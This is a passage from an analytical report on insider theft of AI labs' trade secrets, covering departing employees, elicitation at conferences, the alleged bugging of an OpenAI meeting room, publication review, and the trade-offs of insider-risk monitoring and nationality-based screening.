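
xAI also sued OpenAI and lost. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case for the second time in June 2026 and did not let xAI amend its complaint again. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to disclose secrets or that its engineers knew he might have done so, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Elon Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*. Her ruling didn't settle what Li took.

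OpenAI made an accusation of its own in a court filing on October 14, 2026. It said that an unnamed employee who had come from Apple and stayed six months sent more than 100 files about an unreleased device to personal accounts, some just after midnight on his last day. He then went back to Apple, where OpenAI says he presented its product plans to senior leaders. *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Apple denied the accusation, saying it had found no OpenAI files on its servers and that the phone numbers OpenAI supplied did not match the employee's work number.

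OpenAI made this claim while defending itself against Apple, which had sued it in July for allegedly obtaining hardware secrets through former Apple staff. OpenAI disputes Apple's account but has agreed not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues. The devices of 14 employees will be forensically copied. OpenAI has not filed a counterclaim over its own files. A trial is likely in October 2027.

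### When leavers copy files

*A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (2011), the best-known research on the timing of such thefts, examined 48 cases and came from CERT, a security research group at Carnegie Mellon University. Most of the thieves took material they had permission to use, and many took at least some of it within a month of leaving. Cyberhaven, which sells software for tracking company data, studied about 1.4 million workers in 2022 and also found that more sensitive data left companies in the weeks before people resigned. Its figures are less clear evidence of theft because they include people who sent files to a personal account for innocent reasons.

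The 48 CERT cases are a small sample and include only thieves who were caught. Companies look most closely at people who have just resigned, so they are more likely to catch a thief who copies files in his last week than one who copies files and stays for another two years. The real share of thefts that happen around departure may be lower than in this sample.

Ding fits the pattern only in part. If Google had reviewed the 30 days before his resignation, it would have found the 66 files from December and none of the thousand he copied earlier. A review of the year before he resigned would have missed everything he uploaded in the first seven months of his copying. He began copying files while interviewing for a new job, which an employer usually can't see, and he stayed at Google for another year and a half.

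Still, reviewing departing employees is much more manageable than watching everyone. If a company has 3,000 employees and one in eight leaves each year, about seven people leave in an average week. An analyst could read each one's upload history as far back as the logs go.

### Company laptops and exit procedures

A managed device is a computer that the company owns and configures. The company can block copying to USB drives, block access to personal email and cloud storage, and lock the device remotely. Google locked Ding's laptop remotely, but only after he had spent half an hour deleting thousands of PDF files. He had also been able to use the laptop to reach a personal storage account and install a program for disguising his voice, both of which a stricter configuration would have blocked.

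The most restrictive laptops store almost nothing, because the researcher's code and notes stay on company servers and her screen shows only an image of them. Someone can still photograph the screen with a phone, which would be slow for 14,000 pages but takes a second for a short training recipe. These laptops also inconvenience honest researchers, who can't work on a flight without a connection and may have trouble moving their own open-source code in and out.

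Data-loss prevention would have worked better against Ding if it had checked content as well as labels. Software can compare outgoing text with the company's sensitive documents and recognize long matching passages, even after someone has pasted them into a new file. It works poorly on screenshots, of which Ding uploaded 4,374, and on methods that someone has described in their own words.

Rules about personal accounts are easier to follow when the company offers an alternative to those accounts. A researcher who wants her notes on every device could use an approved notes service that the company controls. A researcher who is worried about finding her next job could ask for a company-approved summary of what she built. Ding said he wanted his files as evidence of his work, and a company that already supplies such evidence has good reason to doubt that explanation.

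An exit procedure for a research employee might run like this:

1. When she resigns, her manager tells the security team the same day. They reduce her access to what she needs for the handover.
2. An analyst checks her uploads, downloads and printing for as far back as the logs go, and asks about anything odd before she leaves.
3. Someone who knows her field goes through her projects with her and tells her which details remain secret. A general reminder about confidentiality is much less useful.
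4. She returns her devices. The company closes her accounts and changes any shared passwords and keys that she knew.
5. She signs a statement of what she has returned and deleted, which the analyst compares with the logs.

The first step has a drawback. If employees know that resigning cuts off their access, anyone who plans to take files will do it before giving notice. A harsh procedure also gives honest people a reason to hide their plans to quit, which leaves the company less time for the handover.

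### Skill, trade secrets and memory

None of these controls can erase what a departing employee remembers. The law tries to separate the general skill that workers can take with them from the trade secrets that belong to their employer. Under US federal law, information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because other people don't know it. The requirement to take reasonable measures gives companies a legal reason to label documents and limit access, since a court may not protect a method that every employee could read and nobody had marked as confidential.

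If the researcher who found the more efficient learning-rate schedule joins a rival, she is allowed to use the skills she learned while her old employer was paying her, such as designing such experiments, reading their results and guessing what to try next. She is not allowed to hand over the schedule, even though she invented it. In many states, this is true even if she takes no files and only remembers it. The Washington Supreme Court, for example, ruled in 1999 that a client list was still a trade secret when a former employee had memorized it.

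In August 2022, Rongshu's chairman asked Ding to tell colleagues about Google's internal library and wondered whether confidentiality rules applied. Ding answered that once a person had left a job, the rules covered documents but not knowledge, and he seems to have believed this. He was right about general knowledge but not about secrets, and he hadn't yet left Google.

Many cases between the two are ambiguous. The researcher also remembers three schedules that failed. When her new team discusses what to test, she doesn't suggest them, and the rival saves several weeks of computing. She has copied nothing and told nobody anything, and she may not notice that she has used her old employer's results. Theft would be very hard to prove, and many people would not call this theft.

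Federal law also does not allow a judge to block someone's new job merely because of what they know, and California's courts reject the argument that a departing employee will inevitably disclose secrets in a similar role. In the xAI case, Judge Lin held that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). A careful employer will still tell new researchers to bring no files and not to share their old company's methods, if only to avoid a lawsuit.

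Nobody can memorize a terabyte of weights or Ding's 14,000 pages, so device and exit controls are still worth having for large files. But a departing researcher can remember a short insight, and for those the compartments that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend matter more. A researcher who knew only how one part of a training recipe behaved can take only that part to her next job.

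## Technical conversation, conferences and publication

Researchers can pass on what they remember without changing employers. They talk about their work with friends, former classmates and strangers at conferences, and no log records what they say.

People speak at about 150 words a minute, or roughly 900 bytes of text. At that rate, a researcher could explain a 10-kilobyte insight in about 11 minutes, while reading out a one-terabyte weights file would take more than 2,000 years. Conversation alone may be enough to steal an insight, but it can only help a thief prepare to steal weights, for example by revealing who has access to them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore treat hidden microphones and visible screens, which hardly threaten weights directly, as high-priority risks to insights.

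### From a friendly question to a confirmed detail

Elicitation, or drawing out secrets through seemingly innocent conversation, doesn't require a disloyal target. The target may never learn that it happened.

Suppose a researcher, Anna, works on ALPINE, the recipe that depends on a high learning rate and very clean data early in training. At a conference, she presents a poster on older work that she published at university. Tom, who works for a rival that wants to know how her company trains its models so cheaply, tells her he runs a small start-up.

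1. Tom prepares. He has read Anna's papers and seen on her public profile that she now works on training.
2. He begins with published work, asking whether the learning-rate result on her poster holds for larger models. She says it mostly does, which he could have guessed.
3. He offers a problem of his own. Whenever he raises the learning rate, he says, his runs fail within the first few thousand steps. She tells him to check his data before he blames the settings, as any good teacher would.
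4. He makes a deliberate mistake. He remarks that the order of the data can't matter, because everybody shuffles it. She says that not everybody does.
5. He suggests a range. He wonders whether a company would have to clean half its data or nearly all of it. She laughs and says it would be far less than that.
6. He checks his guess on someone else. At a party that evening, he tells one of Anna's colleagues, as if it were common knowledge, that their company puts its cleanest data first so that it can start with a high learning rate. The colleague asks who told him.

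Anna could defend each of her answers as general advice, and her colleague only asked a question. Tom still leaves with the central idea of the recipe. He doesn't have the exact settings, but his employer can find those by experiment once it knows what to look for.

Short answers are useful because each one rules out explanations. If Tom arrived with 16 equally likely explanations, four clear yes-or-no answers could identify the right one. Real answers are vaguer, but if they only reduce the list to two, and each explanation costs $500,000 to test, his employer still saves up to $7 million in experiments.

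Refusing to answer can also give something away. If Anna talks freely about chips and model sizes but stops when Tom mentions the order of the data, he learns that the order matters. She would reveal less by giving the same polite refusal to every question about unpublished training, including questions with boring answers. This makes her less interesting to talk to, and she misses out on some honest advice.

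A researcher can't reliably identify someone posing as a founder to extract secrets by his questions, because a real founder with failing training runs would ask the same ones. Scientists also routinely correct each other's mistakes without any plan to extract secrets. A company could ask its staff to report people who keep returning to the same unpublished topic, which would produce far fewer false alarms than reporting every curious stranger.

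Elicitation belongs to human intelligence, the category that RAND's experts ranked as the highest-priority threat. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to researchers' openness, their uncertainty about which details are secret, and conferences and dinners, where strangers have a natural reason to talk to them and they are less cautious than usual. The study's entry on elicitation cites no case involving an AI researcher. That is weak evidence that such cases are rare, since a target who doesn't notice the attempt can't report it.

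### Where researchers talk

Conversation between rivals benefits both sides. In 1987 the economist Eric von Hippel described how engineers at competing American steel mills regularly traded know-how. They helped each other with problems and expected similar help later, but held back anything vital to their own companies. AI researchers can similarly save each other weeks of work by sharing which published methods don't work. But in AI, a remark that seems like a small favor may be worth millions of dollars to the listener.

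At a poster session, an author stands beside her work for an hour or more and answers questions from anyone who stops. Her badge usually shows her employer's name. The poster may contain only approved material, but people ask what she tried next, and a truthful answer often reveals something unpublished. She can agree with her manager beforehand on what she may say about current work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a capable intelligence service could also organize its own conference or invent an academic collaborator to collect information.

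Parties are harder to prepare for. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI employee who warned its board about security, wrote in 2024 that people chattered about secrets at parties in San Francisco. That is one critic's impression, but participants in the RAND study shared this worry. Foreign agents have also used romantic relationships to gain lasting access to people with secrets, and in a small research community an agent can easily meet the same person several times.

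Researchers also have these conversations in group chats, which keep a copy. Suppose eight friends from a doctoral program start a private chat and later work for five different developers. One of them asks why a training run keeps failing, and another replies with a fix her team found last month. Encryption protects the message from outsiders, but the message is now stored on eight phones, and employees of four rival companies can read it. A company could give its staff a quick way to ask whether a fix is secret, though few people will use it for a message that takes ten seconds to write.

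Some researchers in the San Francisco area share houses with employees of other developers. Housemates can accidentally overhear a late call about a failed run or see a diagram on a kitchen whiteboard. Employers have little control over who their staff live with, but they can provide a private place for sensitive calls and ask staff to keep diagrams at the office.

Working in a cafe exposes a researcher's screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite 2016 experiments at 46 companies in eight countries, in which testers tried to read sensitive information off screens and desks. They succeeded in 91 percent of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. 3M, which sells privacy filters for screens, paid for the study, and the testers worked inside offices, so the figure may not hold for cafes. Even so, a filter is cheap and interferes with research much less than a ban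 on working outside the office, though it doesn't stop people nearby from overhearing phone calls.

### Aschenbrenner's draft

Researchers also send drafts to outside friends, who may notice mistakes that colleagues with the same assumptions miss. OpenAI's dismissal of Aschenbrenner in 2024 shows that an employee and a company can seriously disagree about whether this is allowed.

Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June that he had removed a reference to a future computing cluster from his brainstorming memo and then sent it to three outside researchers for comments. He said this was normal practice at OpenAI at the time. He also said that OpenAI had formally warned him for sending his earlier security memo to board members, and that it told him that memo was why it fired him instead of warning him again.

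OpenAI treated the shared document as a leak and disputed both his explanation for his dismissal and his description of its security. It has not published the document or its reasons in full, so outsiders can't judge how sensitive the text was.

If OpenAI is right, three people outside the company received confidential plans that it could not get back. By Aschenbrenner's account, the company treated a custom that everyone followed as an offense once it wanted to punish him. A written rule would have helped in either case. For example, a company could keep a list of outside reviewers who have signed confidentiality agreements, and promise to check any draft meant for them within two working days. A slower check would tempt researchers to resume sending drafts privately.

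### The recorder in OpenAI's meeting room

A thief can also record conversations without taking part in them. In October 2026, US prosecutors accused an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, of hiding a recorder in a room where executives met. No court has decided whether he did it, and most of the public account comes from prosecutors.

Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, joined OpenAI in July 2025. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), he had no authority to enter the room or join meetings there, which often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with government. Only executives and their assistants could reserve the room.

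*FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) describes how the engineer allegedly prepared. In August he asked an internal OpenAI assistant which meeting rooms held six or more people, which of those rooms hosted important meetings, and where the company usually met external partners. In late September, someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask for help building an audio recorder that would encrypt its memory card. Prosecutors attribute these requests to the engineer and have not charged his wife.

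OpenAI staff found the recorder on September 30, about two days after someone plugged it into a USB port on the back of the room's television. The recorder was a thumb-sized hobbyist board wrapped in toilet paper. The room had no camera at the time, but cameras elsewhere in the office recorded Alfozan nearby on ten days that month, including for about four hours on September 28.

By October 5 the room had a camera, which recorded him checking behind the television, according to Gioino. A photo caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* describes the October 5 footage as showing him planting the device, which is hard to reconcile with its discovery five days earlier. On the same day, security staff found a second recording board in a bag he had left in a printer room.

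The FBI arrested him on October 9. He faces one count of intercepting or trying to intercept speech under the federal Wiretap Act, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors have not charged him with stealing trade secrets. OpenAI could not recover or decrypt any files from the memory card, so it is unclear whether the device recorded any conversations.

The court hearings have mostly concerned whether the accused engineer would flee. Ortutay and Marcelo (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly*, report prosecutors' claim that a Saudi military official paid for the one-way ticket the engineer's wife and son used to leave the country the day after his arrest. His lawyers said he had bought the family's original tickets more than two weeks before the alleged bugging, to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors also alleged that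 a member of the Saudi royal family had been recruiting him for an AI project, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026). On October 19, Judge Alex Tse ordered him held pending trial.

On November 24 Tse allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. The defense had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defense was wrong to assume their investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The next day prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, and KQED reported that a judge would hear the request on December 3. Alfozan's lawyer says he has complied with all his release conditions, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors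 Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026).

The case is weak evidence about research culture, because the alleged spying didn't depend on colleagues sharing too freely. Someone willing to hide a recorder in a closed meeting room could do the same at a bank. The case is better evidence that document controls don't protect secrets once people say them aloud. The internal assistant is the only detail that clearly involves openness, because any engineer, including a spy, could use it to find out where executives meet outside partners.

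OpenAI already had a rule that excluded Alfozan from the room, so enforcing it with a locked door and an entry log might have helped more than writing a stricter one. The company could also disable unused USB ports on televisions and inspect sensitive rooms regularly. At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend searching for unknown connected devices and monitoring radio signals. However, a radio search can miss a recorder that saves only to a memory card.

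### Narrower publication

A paper reveals more than a conversation does, and anyone can read it. Developers have responded by publishing less of the research that would help competitors. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. The Information reported that autumn that Meta had added another review for papers from FAIR, its long-established research laboratory. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, though it did publish safety research.

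Security guidance is less strict than some of these policies. In their July 2026 framework, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list formal reviews of publications and media contacts, and rules for social media, only at ISL4. DeepMind's embargo therefore goes beyond what they ask of a company at ISL3.

Companies publish little about how their reviews work, but the researcher who found the more efficient learning-rate schedule might submit her paper, code, slides and poster together. A reviewer who knows the field would then ask what a rival could learn from each, including things she didn't mean to reveal. For example, the axis of a chart might show the size of the company's largest training run, and a settings file in the code might contain another team's method.

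A lawyer checks whether the company wants a patent, because in many countries publishing an invention before applying forfeits the right to one. The reviewers can then approve, delay or refuse the paper, or ask for changes. The researcher might be able to publish her theory of why schedules matter without the schedule itself. Before the conference, she and the reviewers also agree on how she will answer likely questions, since people at her poster will ask about whatever is missing.

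An AI developer has to review a researcher's paper before she submits it to a conference, because the conference will send it to several anonymous experts, some of whom may work for competitors. These experts promise to keep the paper confidential, but they can't forget the good ideas they read in it.

Publication review has drawbacks for researchers, whose careers depend on papers, and for the public, since other scientists can't check unpublished results. Reviewers may also block a paper because it is embarrassing. A person told the Financial Times that DeepMind had held back a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because it might look hostile, while someone close to DeepMind said the company didn't block papers about security flaws. A company could reduce suspicion that reviewers are protecting its image by requiring them to name the secret a paper would reveal, and by letting the author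 appeal to someone outside the communications department.

### When rivals find the same idea

Competitors sometimes find the same ideas within months anyway, which can make all this effort seem pointless. OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without publishing the training method. In January 2025, two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, described how they had trained similar models by rewarding correct answers. OpenAI's secrecy had given it a lead of about four months. The discoveries may not have been fully independent, since o1 had shown that such a model was possible and OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training on its models' outputs.

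Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that some insights give an advantage for only weeks, but think others could stay valuable for years. How long an insight stays valuable affects how much protection is worth paying for. Suppose an insight saves 20 percent of computing costs, and a rival spends $200 million a month on training that could use it. Stealing the insight saves the rival $40 million for every month before it would have found the idea itself. That comes to $160 million over four months and $960 million over two years.

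A rival is also unlikely to find every idea in a training recipe on its own. If a recipe combines ten ideas, and the rival has an independent, even chance of finding each one within six months, it will find five on average. Its chance of finding all ten is about 0.1 percent. Someone who leaks the whole recipe therefore helps the rival a great deal, even if no single idea would have stayed secret for long.

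The objection is much stronger against keeping every secret indefinitely. A company could set a review date for each insight, perhaps six months away, and check whether a competitor has published it or a product has revealed it. If so, researchers could publish their own version and discuss it freely with friends, which would leave them fewer secrets to remember at poster sessions.

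## Hiring, monitoring and trust among colleagues

A company cannot check everything a researcher tells a friend or types on her phone, so it also depends on her loyalty and judgment. AI developers have often assumed that researchers who are good at their jobs have both.

### Hiring on reputation

When a team needs a training specialist, it often starts with people its members already know. Someone remembers a good paper, a former classmate recommends its author, and interviewers test whether she can write code and design experiments. Teams find talented people quickly this way. A colleague who spent two years debugging with her knows more about her ability than an interviewer can learn in an afternoon, and a company that adds three weeks of checks may lose her to a competitor.

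A colleague who recommends a candidate has mostly seen her work. He may not know whether she owns part of another company or whether a foreign official has visited her parents. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) criticizes AI developers for hiring through social networks that outsiders can often see. An intelligence service can use co-author lists and public profiles to work out whose recommendation counts at a company, then look for a candidate that person already likes.

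Reputation makes it difficult to invent a researcher, because five years of papers and a dozen co-authors who remember her would be very hard to fake. A remote software engineer is much easier to invent. In July 2024 KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean who was using a stolen American identity. He passed four video interviews, and his background check came back clean because the identity belonged to a real person. KnowBe4 caught him when his new laptop started loading malware. AI developers also hire engineers and contractors whom nobody on the team has met, and some of these hires need wide access to servers.

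In the securities filing for its November 2026 stock market listing, Anthropic said it had already been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected more of them, Constantin reports. It also warned that competitors and state-backed groups could pressure employees after they joined. Companies often list hypothetical risks in such filings, but Anthropic described the false applicants as something that had happened. It did not say in the statement whether any of them got a job.

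### Trusting colleagues by default

Once a researcher joins, her colleagues generally assume she is honest. Martin and Mercer argue that high trust benefits an organization well beyond security. In a research group, for example, people admit failed experiments sooner if they don't expect anyone to use the failure against them.

Trust among colleagues can make monitoring feel like an accusation. Traders expect their bank to record their calls because it records everyone's. If an AI developer trusts its staff for five years and then installs software that tracks their downloads, they will wonder whom the company suspects. An employee who then gets a call about a large download will probably think she is the suspect.

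Trust also discourages people from reporting a colleague. Suppose an engineer sees a friend photographing another team's whiteboard. There is very likely an innocent explanation. If he reports it and is wrong, he may damage his friend's career, and the friend may guess who did it. The damage could be worse if the friend is in the United States on an H-1B visa, which depends on having an employer. The Trump administration has proposed ending the 60-day grace period that has let workers stay in the country after losing their jobs (Rahman, 2026, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*). If the engineer says nothing and the friend was stealing, he will probably never find out. The intern who scanned Linwei Ding's badge at Google while Ding was in China may have thought of it as an ordinary favor.

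### Gladstone AI's interviews

Gladstone AI, a small company that briefs US officials on AI, has twice interviewed people inside AI developers about security. According to TIME, the State Department commissioned the first study under a $250,000 contract, when Gladstone had four people. VentureBeat reported that the work began in October 2022 and involved more than 200 people, including researchers and executives at AI developers, cybersecurity experts and national security officials.

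TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* describes a study Gladstone published in March 2024, which included interviews with employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Gladstone did not identify which company each complaint concerned. Many technical staff privately thought their employers' security would not withstand a sustained theft attempt by a sophisticated attacker. Many of those who raised concerns expected to lose their influence over later decisions if they went public.

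That June, Gladstone's founders, the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, told The Washington Times (2024) that employees took their laptops to the nearest Starbucks to work. They also said that a security official at one developer told them he wasn't worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the company's work. That is poor reasoning, because a thief could keep a stolen model private or use only the methods behind it.

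The four companies did not immediately answer TIME. Google DeepMind told The Washington Times that it took security seriously, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond. The State Department said Gladstone's assessment did not represent the government's views.

Harris and Harris published their second study in April 2025, after interviewing more than 100 specialists over a year. A former OpenAI researcher told them about two flaws that together would have let someone reach the weights of the company's most valuable model and copy them undetected. He said security staff and managers knew about the flaws and left them open for months. He didn't know whether anyone had fixed them since. At one unnamed developer, employees joked that they were "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on everything they did.

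These interviews are good evidence that some insiders were worried, but people who agree to speak to a security consultancy are not a random sample, and outsiders can't check anonymous claims about unnamed companies. Harris and Harris also relay a claim that foreign states regularly stole leading models' weights, but no public evidence has confirmed it. They conclude that everyone should assume China knows every algorithmic secret at American developers. That may be prudent when planning defenses, but weak security shows only that theft was possible. The brothers' own experience is more direct evidence. They say they were hearing about unreleased training runs as early as 2020, when they were independent researchers with friends in the field.

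Later reporting on OpenAI partly supports this. According to AsiaOne, some employees who warned the company's leaders and board came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about their warnings. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security program is working. One person said that in August 2026 the executive in charge of a new security effort had moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to it.

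### What an insider-risk program does

An insider-risk program combines several ways of noticing that an employee may be stealing or in trouble. Martin and Mercer warn that many personnel security practices have only limited evidence behind them, so companies mostly rely on custom and experience.

Before hiring someone, the company checks her identity. It can meet her in person and call her previous employers on numbers it looked up itself. It can also ask about outside jobs and financial interests, with more thorough checks for people who will work with weights or unpublished methods. Screening can't predict what someone will do years later. Ding uploaded his first Google files three years after he joined, so even a perfect check in 2019 might have found nothing. The company needs to repeat some checks when people move to more sensitive work.

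After an employee joins, behavior monitoring can compare their downloads, login times and building access records with those of their team. Some companies add personnel information, such as a resignation or a bad performance review. This is more intrusive and easy to misuse, since most people who resign or get a bad review don't steal anything.

Employees also need a way to raise concerns about each other. They are more likely to use it if they can report a worry without making an accusation, and if reports usually lead to help for the colleague. Someone who has become secretive and stopped sleeping may be ill, in debt or under threat, and the person who notices shouldn't have to work out which before reporting it.

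A small group, which might include an investigator, a lawyer, someone from human resources and a researcher who understands the work, then reviews each case. Suppose the software flags an engineer who downloaded 900 files at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. The researcher sees that she was on duty and that the files came from a training run that had just failed. The group closes the case in 20 minutes without contacting her. If the files had belonged to another team, the group would check where she had sent them before deciding whether to ask her. Because investigators are insiders too, the group should record which private information it opened and why.

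Supporting staff under strain can prevent some thefts. Counseling, an emergency loan or a fair hearing over a missed promotion may remove a motive. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University argued in 2016 that employees who feel their employer supports them are less likely to harm it, though their evidence was mostly correlational. Unlike most security measures, support also helps employees who would never steal.

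### Fifty false alarms for two thieves

Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, and two of them are stealing from it. Its monitoring software flags 90 percent of thieves and 1 percent of honest people over a year. It will flag, on average:

- 2 × 0.90 = 1.8 thieves
- 4,998 × 0.01 ≈ 50 honest employees

The software flags about 52 people, of whom roughly two are thieves. A flagged employee therefore has about a 3.5 percent chance (1.8 ÷ 51.8) of being a thief, even though the software correctly clears 99 percent of honest employees. If the company ran the test every month with the same error rate, it would get about 600 false alarms a year.

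An alert justifies a quiet look at the logs but not much more. Checking 52 alerts at 20 minutes each takes about 17 hours a year. Questioning all 52 people would do far more damage, because about 50 of them would be honest and would tell their friends they had been questioned.

Better software offers limited help. The false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 percent to about 0.04 percent for half of the alerts to be correct. A second test with the same error rates would cut the 50 false alarms to fewer than one and still catch 1.6 thieves on average, but only if the two tests made independent mistakes. Deadlines make honest people download more files and work at odd hours, which could trigger both tests.

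Limiting access helps more. If only 300 people can reach the weights, and the two thieves want them, the company can test only those 300 and expect three false alarms a year. All these rates are invented, and a 90 percent detection rate is generous for a thief who copies a few files a day.

### Recruiting investigators from the FBI and CIA

In August 2025, OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, to run its corporate security. It has also recruited from the CIA. Anthropic has hired from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. Constantin, citing the Financial Times, adds that Anthropic described its personnel vetting as strict.

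*The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) gives hiring figures that Reuters compiled from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. Anthropic made 33 counterintelligence hires in roughly the first ten months of 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI made 22, up from nine the year before. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000, and a former Secret Service agent told Reuters that there were too few experienced people to fill them.

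The job descriptions have also changed. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article in the Chinese business press, compares two OpenAI advertisements. In early 2024 the company wanted an insider-risk investigator with at least three years' experience. By November 2026 it wanted a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance to run months-long inquiries combining logs, forensic evidence and interviews.

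Eric O'Neill, who used to work in FBI counterintelligence, told Fortune that a spy's approach to an employee may begin with a business introduction or on a dating app. Warning signs include a relationship that moves unusually fast and requests to meet influential colleagues. He also thinks companies need a way for others to step in when an executive won't listen. An insider-risk program that exempts senior people leaves out some of those a foreign intelligence service would most like to reach.

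Intelligence officers are used to workplaces where everyone accepted intrusive checks as a condition of the job. Most AI researchers never agreed to such checks, and they may stop sharing information with an investigator who treats them as if they had. The investigator also needs a researcher's help to judge whether a large download of code is suspicious.

### State pressure and the field's foreign researchers

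The hardest argument about screening concerns nationality. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese citizens and organizations to support the state's intelligence work. In June 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee cited the law in a letter asking the US energy secretary to restrict Chinese nationals' access to the US national laboratories. The laboratories recorded more than 5,000 visits by Chinese nationals in the 2025 fiscal year. IANS's *Senate Republicans Push to Restrict Chinese Access to US National Labs* (2026) reports that the senators have also introduced a bill, the GATE Act, to limit that access. The letter did not concern AI companies, but the same reasoning would apply to them.

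A legal duty to cooperate doesn't show how often people cooperate. Intelligence professionals told Harris and Harris that the Chinese government usually starts with small punishments, such as limiting a relative's health care or career, and can go as far as imprisoning family members. One former official, repeating a dormitory assistant's account, described a power cut at a Berkeley dormitory that terrified Chinese students because they would miss a compulsory check-in. This evidence is second-hand, but the general method resembles the coercion of Ukrainian officers that Russia is accused of.

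Several former officials also said that China's Ministry of State Security selects targets more by ethnicity than by citizenship, and that some targets are US citizens. If so, a ban on Chinese nationals would miss many of the people under pressure. A ban based on ethnicity would be illegal, and it would punish people because a government might threaten their relatives.

American AI research also depends heavily on foreigners. A senior researcher at a leading developer told Gladstone that well over half of his research colleagues were foreign-born and that a fairly high share were Chinese nationals. The research group MacroPolo examined authors at a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that 38 percent of the top researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. Where someone studied is only a rough guide to nationality, but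 the figures suggest that excluding Chinese researchers would remove much of the field's talent. Some of those excluded would presumably go to work for Chinese developers.

Visa rules also give the American government power over foreign staff at AI developers. Rahman reports that Anthropic told investors its positions on AI policy could expose its staff to "targeted immigration or visa actions", and counts 219 H-1B approvals for the company between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. Anthropic also warned that stricter immigration policy could make recruiting harder.

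### The China Initiative and the JASON report

The United States has already tried a program organized around one country, the China Initiative, which the Justice Department started in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and trade-secret theft. MIT Technology Review examined 77 of its cases in December 2021 and found that only 19 included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers trade-secret theft as well as economic espionage. Many of the others accused academics of hiding ties to China from the agencies that funded them. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter of all defendants had been convicted by then.

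Some cases under the Justice Department's China Initiative involved real espionage. A jury convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of plotting to steal jet engine technology. But a judge acquitted Anming Hu, a professor in Tennessee, in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen of MIT in January 2022. The department ended the initiative a month later. Matthew Olsen, who ran its national security division, said he had found no bias in the prosecutions but that the label had contributed to a harmful perception of bias.

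Fear spread well beyond the defendants. In a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, published by Yu Xie and colleagues in 2023, 42 percent were afraid to conduct research and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Worried scientists may have been more likely to respond, so the true shares could be lower. An employee who fears being investigated merely for his background has good reason to avoid the security team, even when he needs its help.

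JASON, a group of independent scientists that advises the US government, had recommended a different approach in December 2019, when the National Science Foundation asked it how to protect open research. JASON found real problems with foreign influence but poor evidence of their scale, and it considered foreign researchers essential to American science. It advised against new restrictions on basic research and wanted universities to treat undisclosed foreign commitments as breaches of research integrity, whatever the person's nationality. JASON was considering work that scientists intended to publish, so its case against restrictions doesn't apply to secret training methods, but its advice to judge people by what they fail to disclose applies at least as well to a company.

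### Screening by origin or by conduct

Supporters of screening by origin can make a statistical argument. If foreign intelligence services concentrate on one group of employees, a company gets more real thieves per alert by watching that group. The invented company from the earlier example shows how far this goes. Suppose 1,000 of its 5,000 employees are citizens of one rival state, and its software has the same error rates as before:

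| Whom the company monitors | False alarms | Thieves found | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 employees | 50 | 1.8 | 3.5% |
| 1,000 citizens of the rival state, including both thieves | 10 | 1.8 | 15% |
| The same 1,000, including only one of the thieves | 10 | 0.9 | 8% |
| 300 people with access to the weights, including both thieves | 3 | 1.8 | 38% |

Screening employees by origin works better than watching everyone if all the thieves belong to the screened group. But the company won't watch a thief from outside that group, and a foreign intelligence service that knows the rule can recruit one. Screening by access works better for model weights because anyone who steals them must have access to them. It is less effective for a research insight that half the company has heard.

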